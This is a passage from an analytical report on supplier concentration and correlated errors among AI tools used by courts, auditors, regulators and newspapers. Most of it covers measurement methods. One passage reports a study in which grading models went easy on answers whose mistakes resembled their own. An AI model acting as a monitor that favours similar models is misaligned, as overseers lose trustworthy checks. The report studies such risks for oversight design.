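Institutions can each diversify without reducing the group's concentration, because overlap between them can rise as concentration inside each one falls. For example, if a court that buys only from A and an audit office that buys only from B both start dividing their work evenly between the two suppliers, the mean inside HHI falls from 1 to 0.5 and overlap rises from 0 to 0.5. The pooled HHI stays at 0.5.

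Something similar seems to have happened in American retail and other product markets. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites a finding by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. If each place's weight stayed fixed, the formula implies that different places came to share more of the same firms.

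With two equally weighted institutions, the inside HHI and the overlap each have half the weight in the pooled HHI. Overlap has 80 percent of the weight with five institutions and 98 percent with 50, so for a large group the pooled HHI is almost the same as average overlap. With unequal weights w(i) that add up to 1, each institution's inside HHI is multiplied by w(i)² and each ordered pair's overlap by w(i) × w(j). Weighting a court system of 25,000 people and an audit office of 300 by head count would give their overlap 2.3 percent of the total weight and the courts' own HHI 97.6 percent. Equal weights are the better default for monitoring how independent checks are of one another.

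### Two groups with the same index

Suppose, for simplicity, that five checks (a court, a legislature, a regulator, an audit office and a newspaper) do all the work in question with AI. In one arrangement, each uses a different supplier. In the other, each divides its work equally among the same five suppliers.

| | Separate suppliers | Shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inside HHI | 1 | 0.2 |
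| Mean overlap | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pooled HHI | 1/5 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.2/5 + 4/5 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Effective number for the group | 5 | 5 |
| Mean common share | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of losing one supplier | One check loses all this work | Every check loses a fifth |

Suppliers' sales totals wouldn't distinguish the two arrangements either, because each supplier has a fifth of the business in both. Noguer i Alonso and Tasitsiomi prove that, in general, no formula can recover who holds what from the totals for each investor and each stock. They recommend several indicators instead of a single number.

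One of their indicators, the "dependence index", could badly mislead a monitor that chose it for its name. It measures how far investors' holdings depart from a common mix, so it is zero when everyone holds the same things in the same proportions. In the table above, it would be 4 for the separate suppliers and 0 for the shared ones. A low value means that institutions have similar supplier mixes.

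Which arrangement is safer depends on how much of its work a check can lose and still function. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given month, and a check stops if it loses more than half its work. If the checks share five suppliers, a check stops only when at least three of the five fail.

| In a given month | Separate suppliers | Shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|
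| Chance that a particular check stops | 10% | 0.86% |
| Average number of checks stopped | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Chance that all five stop | 0.001% | 0.86% |

Sharing makes each check much safer, but it makes the loss of all five about 860 times as likely. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this tension in models of banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. Diversifying lowers a bank's own risk of failure, but it can raise the chance of multiple failures if many banks diversify in the same way. They suggest that regulators reward "diverse diversification", in which banks spread their risks in different ways.

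Their argument depends on the harm growing faster than the number of failures. In the example here, separate suppliers are better only if losing all five checks is more than about 58 times as bad as losing one. That may well be true for accountability, because a newspaper can expose an abuse while the courts are closed, but no check is left to notice one when all five are down. Still, the choice between shared and separate suppliers isn't obvious, and a monitor that treats all overlap as harmful is making an unstated assumption about it.

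The result also depends on assuming that a check survives losing half its work. If losing more than a tenth stops it, a single failure among the shared suppliers would stop all five checks, and the chance of such a failure is 41 percent a month.

### The single-supplier loss count

A more direct measure is the number of institutions that would be in trouble if one supplier disappeared. For institution i, task k and supplier v, the loss is

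L(i,k,v) = t(i,k,v) × (1 − r(i,k,v))

Here t is the supplier's share of the whole task, including the part that staff do without AI. The replaced fraction, r, is the share of the supplier's work that staff or other suppliers could take over within the longest tolerable wait. The loss count C(v,f) is the number of institutions for which L exceeds a chosen fraction f on at least one accountability task.

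The register's substitutability scores give a first estimate of r. For scores of 0 and 1, r is 0, and for a score of 3 it is normally 1. For a score of 2, r is between 0 and 1, and switching the tool off for a day can help estimate it.

The next table is hypothetical. It shows one task at each institution and what would happen if supplier A disappeared.

| Institution | A's share of the task | Replaced in time | Loss |
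|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Legislature | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Regulator | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| Audit office | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Newspaper | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The newspaper uses A the most but would lose the least if A became unavailable. The legislature would lose the most, even though it uses A for less than half the task, because it has no replacement.

The count depends on the chosen fraction, f. It is 5 if f is 5 percent, 4 at 10 percent, 3 at 20 percent, 2 at 25 percent, 1 at 30 percent and 0 at 40 percent. With the five shared suppliers, the count drops from 5 to 0 when f reaches 20 percent. With separate suppliers, it is 1 for any f below 100 percent. Whoever chooses f could therefore make shared suppliers look harmless or disastrous. The monitor should publish the count at several fractions, chosen before it sees the results. It can also let each institution set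 f for each task, based on how much extra work its staff could absorb. An audit office in a quiet month might absorb a quarter, but a newspaper on election night could probably absorb almost nothing.

Studies of the web have used simpler versions of this count. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018) mapped the outside companies behind the 100,000 most popular websites, and linked a site to a provider only when the site relied on that provider alone. It labelled sites with several providers "Multiple", which in effect assumes that any second supplier fully replaces the first. The method needs no estimates of r, so it is a sensible start when data are poor, but it treats a court with an untested backup as safe.

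European financial law addresses the same problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets criteria for designating technology suppliers as critical to finance. One criterion, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*, is the share of financial firms in each category that use the same supplier for critical or important functions. Another is the share of firms for which no alternative supplier has the capacity to provide the same service (Springlex's *Article 5 Degree of substitutability* (2024)).

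Both the breakdown by type and the capacity test are worth copying. The count needs a breakdown by type because three newspapers among two hundred are not equivalent to a country's only supreme court, audit office and financial regulator. The capacity test addresses a flaw in the hypothetical table, where each institution estimated its replacement separately. If the court, the regulator and the newspaper all plan to switch to supplier B at the same time, B may not have enough capacity. Even if it does, all three will then depend on B. The monitor can check for this shared dependence by repeating the count as if everyone had switched.

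Where the register marks two suppliers as "required" for the same feature, each should get the feature's full share in the loss count, even though the shares then add up to more than 100 percent. For the HHI and the overlap, the shares have to add up to 100 percent, so the monitor splits the feature between the two suppliers.

### Layer by layer

The monitor repeats every calculation for each layer, changing only which column of the register the names come from. In this hypothetical group, each institution uses one product for all of one task and has no replacement for it.

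| Institution | Product | Model developer | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Product 1 | X | Z |
| Legislature | Product 2 | X | Z |
| Regulator | Product 3 | X | Z |
| Audit office | Product 4 | Y | Z |
| Newspaper | Product 5 | Y | Z |

At the model layer, four of the ten pairs of institutions share a developer, so the mean overlap is 0.4. The pooled HHI is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which matches the formula's result of 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.4.

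| Layer | Mean overlap | Pooled HHI | Effective number | Highest loss count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| Model developer | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Cloud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The overlap rises from none to complete, although no institution has changed anything. A monitor that recorded only products would report five independent checks.

Overlap can't fall when the monitor merges columns, for example by combining products with the same vendor, vendors with the same parent or parents in the same country. Merging suppliers a and b replaces s(i,a)s(j,a) + s(i,b)s(j,b) with [s(i,a) + s(i,b)] × [s(j,a) + s(j,b)], which can't be smaller. But overlap can fall between the product and model layers, because one product can use different models. Two courts with the same CoCounsel licence can set its document-review feature to models from different developers, which gives an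 overlap of 1 at the product layer and 0 at the model layer for that feature.

The number of dependent institutions that each lower layer adds has to be measured. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) examined popular websites in many countries, some of which relied on content delivery networks, companies that store copies of a site's pages close to its readers. On average, 30.3 percent of these networks depended on an outside company for DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address. Counting this indirect dependence added only 26 websites to the total that depended on outside DNS companies. The effect could be larger for AI, where a handful of clouds host most products. The number of additional dependent institutions is worth publishing for each layer. If a layer keeps adding none, the monitor can collect data on it less often.

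The same company may appear in more than one layer. The 2018 web study found that 88 percent of sites relying on the certificate company Comodo also used Cloudflare for DNS and content delivery. Separate calculations for certificates and delivery would miss this overlap. The AI equivalent is a company that both develops models and runs a cloud, as Google does. Suppose two of the five checks use Google's model, and two others use different models in Google's cloud. Google's loss count is 2 at each layer, but a dispute that led it to close every account would affect four checks. The monitor should therefore also count every institution that a company reaches through any layer. In their map of the supply chain, Cen and colleagues use "descendants" for a similar group, all the organisations directly or indirectly downstream of a supplier.

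A register can probably stop at the cloud, although concentration is higher further up the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an HHI of about 1,150 for model usage, 1,410 for cloud services, 4,174 for the fast memory used in AI chips, and 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where one company has about 90 percent of the business. A halt in chip packaging would limit how fast suppliers could add capacity, but it wouldn't shut down the computers that already run a court's research tool, so packaging belongs in a note on long-term risk.

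### Ranges for unknown shares

A register will have many cells marked "unknown". Instead of filling them with estimates, the monitor can calculate lower and upper limits for concentration and overlap, as with the blank vendor fields in the US inventory. *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (2025) deals with a similar problem in income statistics, where researchers know only the band into which each person's income falls. Any rule for choosing a point within the band relies on an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

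Suppose a court and a regulator have these shares, all their work uses AI, and neither has a replacement.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Regulator | 30% | 0% | 30% | 40% |

The HHI is lowest if the unknown work is spread over many tiny suppliers, since each one's squared share is close to zero. The court's minimum is therefore 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.20. *Artificial Intelligence* uses this convention for small suppliers that its sources don't report separately, so its index values are minimums. The HHI is highest if all the unknown work belongs to the largest known supplier, so the court's maximum is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. The same reasoning gives the range for the other measures.

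| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Court's HHI | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Regulator's HHI | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Overlap | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Common share | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pooled HHI | 0.155 | 0.595 |
| Loss count for A, f = 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Loss count for A, f = 25% | 2 | 2 |

Splitting the court's unknown work evenly between A and B would give an HHI of 0.52, but that is only one of many possible values between 0.20 and 0.68. The last row shows that both institutions would certainly lose more than a quarter of their work without A, whatever the unknown cells contain. Because the loss count can be exact even when every index is known only as a range, it makes sense to check it before spending money on filling gaps.

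The highest values in the table can't all be true at once. Overlap reaches 0.56 if all the unknown work belongs to A. The common share reaches 1 only if the unknown work gives the two institutions identical mixes, which requires some of it to belong to B and C. In a larger group, finding the allocations that give the highest and lowest values requires software. The pooled HHI is always highest when all the unknown work goes to the supplier that already has the largest pooled share.

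Unknown cells are sometimes linked. For example, nobody outside LexisNexis knows how Lexis+ with Protégé divides uploaded files among its five AI providers. If two courts use only that feature, treating their model cells as unrelated gives an overlap between 0 and 1. But if LexisNexis divides both courts' requests in the same way, the overlap is the HHI of the product's mix, which is at least 0.2 with five companies. If the vendor confirmed that every customer gets the same mix, the minimum would rise without the vendor disclosing the mix.

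Evidence grades should be handled the same way. The monitor can calculate each measure once with every cell as recorded, and again with all the C and D cells changed to "unknown". For example, the court's research tool is recorded as "probably Claude" with a grade of C, so its developer would be Anthropic in the first calculation and unknown in the second. If both calculations lead to the same conclusion, the monitor doesn't need to resolve the doubtful cells.

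*The AI Risk Observatory* provides a real example with its counts of AI vendors mentioned in company reports for 2025. It lists 444 mentions in all, including 154 of named vendors other than Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and 65 of an unnamed provider.

- Lowest HHI: square only the four leading vendors' shares, which gives (98² + 47² + 42² + 38²)/444², or 0.076.
- Highest HHI: give Microsoft all 65 unnamed mentions, and pack the 154 others into as few vendors as possible, none with more than OpenAI's 38. The result is 0.192.

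The effective number of vendors is therefore between 5 and 13. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, that is about 760 to 1,920 points, which includes the 1,800 mark above which US merger authorities call a market highly concentrated. The range for all companies that use AI would be wider, because most reports that mention AI name no vendor.

### Matching measures to routes

The loss count is the best measure for loss of service. The monitor should account for replacements and calculate the count separately for vendors, model developers and clouds, since an outage can start at any of them.

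Which supplier arrangement is worse when access is withdrawn depends on who orders the withdrawal. A supplier that wants to punish one regulator can act alone, and the regulator's own HHI indicates its exposure. Separate suppliers are worse in this case, because each could stop one check entirely, while a shared supplier could take away at most a fifth of it. If a government orders the withdrawal, the loss count has to group suppliers by country, and a replacement from the same country shouldn't reduce the loss.

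For errors that appear in many places, overlap should be measured at the level of the model, including any base model. Suppose each model is wrong on 2 percent of cases, the same model gives both institutions the same wrong answer, and different models err independently. If two institutions have an overlap of 0.4, both receive a wrong answer on 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02² of cases, or 0.82 percent, compared with 0.04 percent if they had no overlap. The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, and results from tests of error correlation have to be used instead. Having a replacement available doesn't reduce this risk, so the calculation doesn't include it.

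Pairwise overlap doesn't measure how often a whole group relies on one supplier. To calculate that, the monitor multiplies all the institutions' shares for each supplier and adds the results: Σᵥ Πᵢ s(i,v). With the five shared suppliers, the result is 5 × 0.2⁵, so all five institutions use the same supplier in one case in 625 if each picks a supplier at random for each case. If all five always use the same supplier for tax files, the rate for those files is 100%.

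Two measures show how far one company's influence extends in a case of deliberate steering. The pooled share P(v) is the fraction of the group's work that someone inside supplier v could alter. The loss count, with f set to zero and no allowance for replacements, is the number of checks that person could reach. With shared suppliers, one person could reach all five checks but only a fifth of their work, while with separate suppliers the same person could reach only one check but everything it does with AI.

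## Testing whether different models fail together

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, so a court and an audit office may share errors even if they buy from different suppliers. The overlap calculations treated different models' mistakes as unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, and on those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, so a register would count Google and Writer as separate suppliers.

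Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. A register can help identify which pairs of tools to examine, but measuring the correlation requires testing both tools on cases with known answers.

### Running the test

The monitor runs the tools that different institutions use on the same cases. It should test the whole product, because a research tool that looks up judgments in a database may make different errors from the model alone. Closed files are the best source of cases, since staff have already established the right answer.

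| Task | Test cases | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | Real citations, invented ones, and real ones that don't support the argument | Accepting a bad citation; rejecting a good one |
| Summarising evidence | Files in which staff have marked the facts that decided the case | Omitting or misstating a marked fact |
| Spotting irregular spending | Payments that auditors have already investigated | Missing an irregular payment; flagging a proper one |

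Unpublished files are safer test cases than published ones, which a model may have read during training. A tool's answers vary between attempts, so testers should run each tool on each case several times. They should count missed problems and false alarms separately, because a tool can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding the other.

Suppose an audit office and a newspaper use different tools, and the monitor gives both tools 500 payments that investigators found to be irregular.

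| | Newspaper's tool finds it | Newspaper's tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office's tool finds it | 405 | 45 |
| Audit office's tool misses it | 20 | 30 |

Of the 500 payments, the audit office's tool misses 50 (10 percent) and the newspaper's misses 75 (15 percent). If the misses were unrelated, we would expect both tools to miss 0.10 × 0.15 × 500, or 7.5, of the same payments, which is 1.5 percent. Instead, 30 payments are missed by both, four times as many. This joint miss rate of 6 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 8 percent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

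The usual measure of correlation for right-or-wrong results is the phi coefficient. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates and p₁₂ as the rate at which both are wrong,

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here φ is (0.06 − 0.015)/0.107, or 0.42. It is 0 when both tools fail together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. It can't reach 1 if the tools' error rates differ, so its maximum here is 0.79.

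When a question has many possible wrong answers, the monitor should also record how often the tools give the same one. If two tools misread a statute differently, someone may notice the conflict, but identical misreadings create no conflict to notice.

### What the studies found

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the 14,042 questions, which had three wrong options each, the models matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a harder set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, 349 models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

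Having the same developer explained only part of this. On the first set, two models from one company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. On the second set, the increases were about 7 points for a shared company and 5 points for higher accuracy. Buying the most accurate model from each of several developers may therefore bring less diversity than it seems to.

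Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. Their measure, CAPA, takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, and divides the result by the most that could remain:

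(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it can use the probability a model gives each option as well as its final choice. In the spending example, the two tools agree on 435 of 500 payments (87 percent). Their accuracy alone would produce 78 percent agreement, so the result is (0.87 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.41.

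Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated, because each model makes fewer errors. Two models that are each wrong on 20 percent of cases, with φ of 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8 percent. Two that are each wrong on 5 percent, with φ of 0.6, are both wrong on 3.1 percent. An institution that switches to the second pair would see fewer joint errors even though the correlation has doubled. The monitor should therefore publish the joint error rate alongside φ.

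Similar mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models, which were not given the correct answers, mark 39 others' written answers to 8,707 questions. The marking models favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama 51 percent. The bias held across developers and remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. If a ministry drafts a report with one company's model and an audit office checks it with another's, the check could therefore miss errors that both models make.

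Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task similar to choosing which complaints to investigate. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for every job. If five institutions each read the top-ranked quarter of the same 20,000 complaints, about 4,700 would go unread with unrelated rankings and 15,000 with identical ones.

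The test closest to a court's work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 90.5 percent, while a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one. Models with similar accuracy tended to answer alike, so Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. The models had no access to legal databases, so these figures may not apply to research products that give models such access.

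Comparing models works much better for detecting invented citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 academic citations from ten models, reports that accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when at least three models gave the same reference. This is probably because a reference can be invented in countless ways, so two models seldom invent the same one, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers to choose from. A court could screen the references in a brief this way, but it would still have to check that a real judgment supports the argument, and several models might give the same fictitious case if it has spread online.

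Regulators and finance ministries also have to make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models function as one.

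That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 40 and 60 percent. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, although their forecasts are unrelated. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. The human figures also come from other studies, so they may not be comparable.

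Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the forecasting community's predictions moved towards the models' forecasts. But once Spiro allowed for movement towards the true outcome, the models' influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people were unaffected.

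### Predicting joint failure without known answers

Test sets with known answers are expensive. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict joint failure from ordinary writing instead. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much better two models' texts compressed together than separately, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. To exclude similarity due only to how often each character appears, they scrambled each text and subtracted the similarity that remained.

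They then ran the models five times each on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured each pair's excess joint failure, which is how often both gave the same wrong answer beyond what the other 36 models' answers would predict. Pairs whose writing differed more failed together less often. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and excess joint failure was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Excess joint failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar.

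The method uses only models' output, not their training records, to infer differences in how they produce text, so a monitor could apply it to closed products. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in rank, so the method can help choose which pairs to test first but can't show that a particular pair is safe. The finding also depends on a correction. Before Tieman and Markou subtracted the effect of the scrambled text, pairs that differed more had slightly more joint failure. They also left open whether choosing dissimilar models improves a group's results.

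### The choice of baseline

Every measure of excess agreement needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the analyst's choice of baseline, models and questions can determine the result. The baselines in Kim et al. and Goel et al. allowed for accuracy or for the number of wrong options. Jo et al. reanalysed the same kind of data but also gave each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

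For example, suppose two tools look for irregularities in 500 hard cases. Each gets 200 wrong, independently of the other, so both are wrong on 80. Neither makes mistakes on easy cases. The table shows what the analyst finds when adding easy cases to the test.

| Test set | Both wrong | Expected from accuracy alone | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard cases | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 500 hard and 500 easy | 80 | 40 | 0.25 |
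| 500 hard and 1,500 easy | 80 | 20 | 0.33 |

The tools make the same 80 joint errors in every row. φ stays at 0 when the baseline treats hard and easy cases separately, but rises as the monitor adds easy cases when the baseline uses only overall accuracy.

Allowing for difficulty can also hide shared failures. Analysts usually infer difficulty from how many models fail, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues found that the errors of OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, seemed almost uncorrelated until other developers' models were added to the analysis. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For one of their two main data sets, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the test could not detect their dependence. In the other, models clustered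 by developer, which they took as evidence of some real monoculture.

They recommend choosing and justifying the models, questions and baselines on theoretical grounds, then checking whether the conclusion holds under a different baseline. For accountability institutions, difficulty should be judged by how well people do. Experienced auditors can examine a sample of the test payments without AI. If they easily find irregularities that both tools miss, the problem lies with the tools, and the monitor should count those misses as shared error. If the auditors miss them too, a different tool may not help.

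A flawed question can create the same confusion. In the Colombian test, all 15 models failed five questions. The researchers attributed two of these failures to answers such as "both" or "none of the above", one to a document the models hadn't received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a disputed legal doctrine. At least some of the five therefore aren't evidence of shared ignorance of Colombian law.

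The raw joint error rate, measured on cases sampled like the institutions' real work, is the most useful figure for estimating how much abuse could go undetected. A baseline matters when the monitor wants to know why the errors coincide, or whether buying a different model would make them coincide less often.

### The debate over shared algorithms

The academic argument about sharing began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an outage or sudden shock. In its model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some such algorithm that both firms would choose even though the two people they hired would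 be worse on average than if both had used their own staff. The second firm to hire loses because it has to take the runner-up on the shared list, when a separate ranking with different mistakes would have given it a better candidate.

A shared AI tool can help each institution catch more abuses while reducing the share they catch together. Suppose a court and an audit office each catch 80 percent of abuses, independently of each other. Together they catch 96 percent, because only 4 percent escape both. If both then rely completely on the same tool, which catches 90 percent, each improves its own record, but together they also catch only 90 percent. If only the court adopts the tool, together they catch 98 percent. A manager who looks only at one institution's results would approve the tool for both, even though they would catch fewer abuses together.

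Hedden and Raghavan reply to this and other objections to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that a fixed number of jobs limits the harm of exclusion, and they also examine gaming, lost information and failure to explore. Raghavan has also co-written work on the other side of the argument.

One worry is that a single algorithm is easier to game because everyone has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants can also game a varied system, by concentrating on one firm and learning what its algorithm rewards. That works because an applicant needs only one job. A fraudulent contractor, however, has to get past every check, so learning to fool one tool is enough only if every check uses it. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one algorithm is easier to examine for bias than many, which is an advantage for accountability too. Once someone finds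 a fault in a shared tool, a single correction reaches every institution.

To avoid losing information, they propose pooling many estimates in one shared system. In the example with the court and the audit office, a combined tool that flagged whatever either method caught would reach 96 percent, but with more false alarms. Pooling helps only if the estimates draw on different information. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that every model in a group is wrong on the same case, and show that some joint failures come from the training data. If one example in 10,000 shows a particular kind of fraud, a training set of 10,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing none. All the models trained on that set may then miss that kind of fraud, however many models there are. With 50,000 examples, the chance that the set contains none falls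 to 0.7 percent.

Hedden and Raghavan also rely on competition. They cite a result that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in the hiring market it models. Competition protects against that risk because a firm profits from finding good applicants whom its rivals overlooked. A newspaper has a similar incentive, because it gains readers from a story that others missed. A court gains nothing comparable from catching what an audit office missed, and each rarely knows what the other overlooked.

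Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. They simulated people who repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one with the better record. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could put them all off the better option. Separate groups with separate records identified it more often. A tool that sends inspectors to the kinds of company where they found violations before has the same weakness, since it may never gather data on a kind that happened to look clean at first. If five regulators share the tool, none of them will inspect that kind. Choosing a small share of inspections at random would reduce this risk without a change of supplier.

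### Effective independent checks

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of checks. For n checks with an average pairwise error correlation of ρ,

effective independent checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), for n equally accurate yes-or-no votes with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The average of the n votes varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent votes. For five votes with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.67.

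| ρ | Five checks count as | Fifty checks count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 8.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 |

As the number of checks n grows, the number of independent checks they are worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of checks is worth more than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

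The monitor has to put error correlations into this formula, whereas *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used the votes themselves. Five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and the variance in the number of "yes" votes was 3.1 times what independent votes would have produced. That implies a correlation of about 0.52, which makes the five votes equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But models also vote alike when they are all correct, so 1.6 probably understates how much independent protection the five provide.

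The effective number of checks does not measure the chance that all of them fail at once. Suppose each of five checks misses one abuse in ten, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If all five copy one answer on half of the cases and work independently on the rest, all five miss the same 5 percent of abuses. If instead the cases vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution), all five miss the same 2.4 percent. The effective number is 1.67 either way. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula for the effective number directly compares average errors only when every judge's errors have the same variance.

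### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a model that estimates joint failure directly. The beta-factor model assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a cause that defeats all the components at once, and treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of n checks fails with probability p,

chance that all fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Suppose each of five checks fails 1 percent of the time.

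| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

When 10 percent of failures are shared, all five checks fail together about ten million times as often as independent checks would. The pairwise error correlation is only about 0.1, so the first formula gives a reassuring 3.6 effective checks. The beta-factor result better indicates whether an abuse could escape all five.

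Adding checks does little to prevent failures that share a common cause. With β at 10 percent, two checks fail together 1.08 times in a thousand, and five fail together 1.00 times. Reducing β to 1 percent would help far more than adding three overseers who use similar models.

β is hard to measure when tools are accurate. In 1,000 test cases, two tools that each err 1 percent of the time and share a tenth of their errors should fail together about once. A test with no joint failures at all would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, three times the true one. The monitor needs tens of thousands of cases or a good reason to estimate β some other way.

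Nuclear engineers also have few joint failures to study. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes methods that build β from scores for a system's features. It distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which lets the cause reach several components. For AI tools, the cause of an error could be an amendment to a statute, and the coupling factor could be an outdated legal database that two tools share. A monitor could score each pair of institutions on whether they share a base model, database and vendor instructions, which a register should already record, then check the scores against any joint errors the tests find. The scores would start as guesses, so the results should be reported as ranges.

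When checks differ in reliability, β should apply to the failure rate of the most reliable one, as in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which models groups of AI agents. If four checks each fail 5 percent of the time and the fifth fails 0.5 percent of the time, all five can't fail together more than 0.5 percent of the time.

### What the formulas leave out

The beta-factor model cannot represent a cause that defeats several checks but not all of them. If a court, a regulator and an audit office use one developer's model while a legislature and a newspaper use another's, an error in the first model affects three of the five checks. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the alpha-factor model, which estimates the fraction of failures that involve exactly one check, exactly two, and so on. This model is more realistic,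 but it needs five fractions for five checks, and there is seldom enough data on joint failures to estimate them well.

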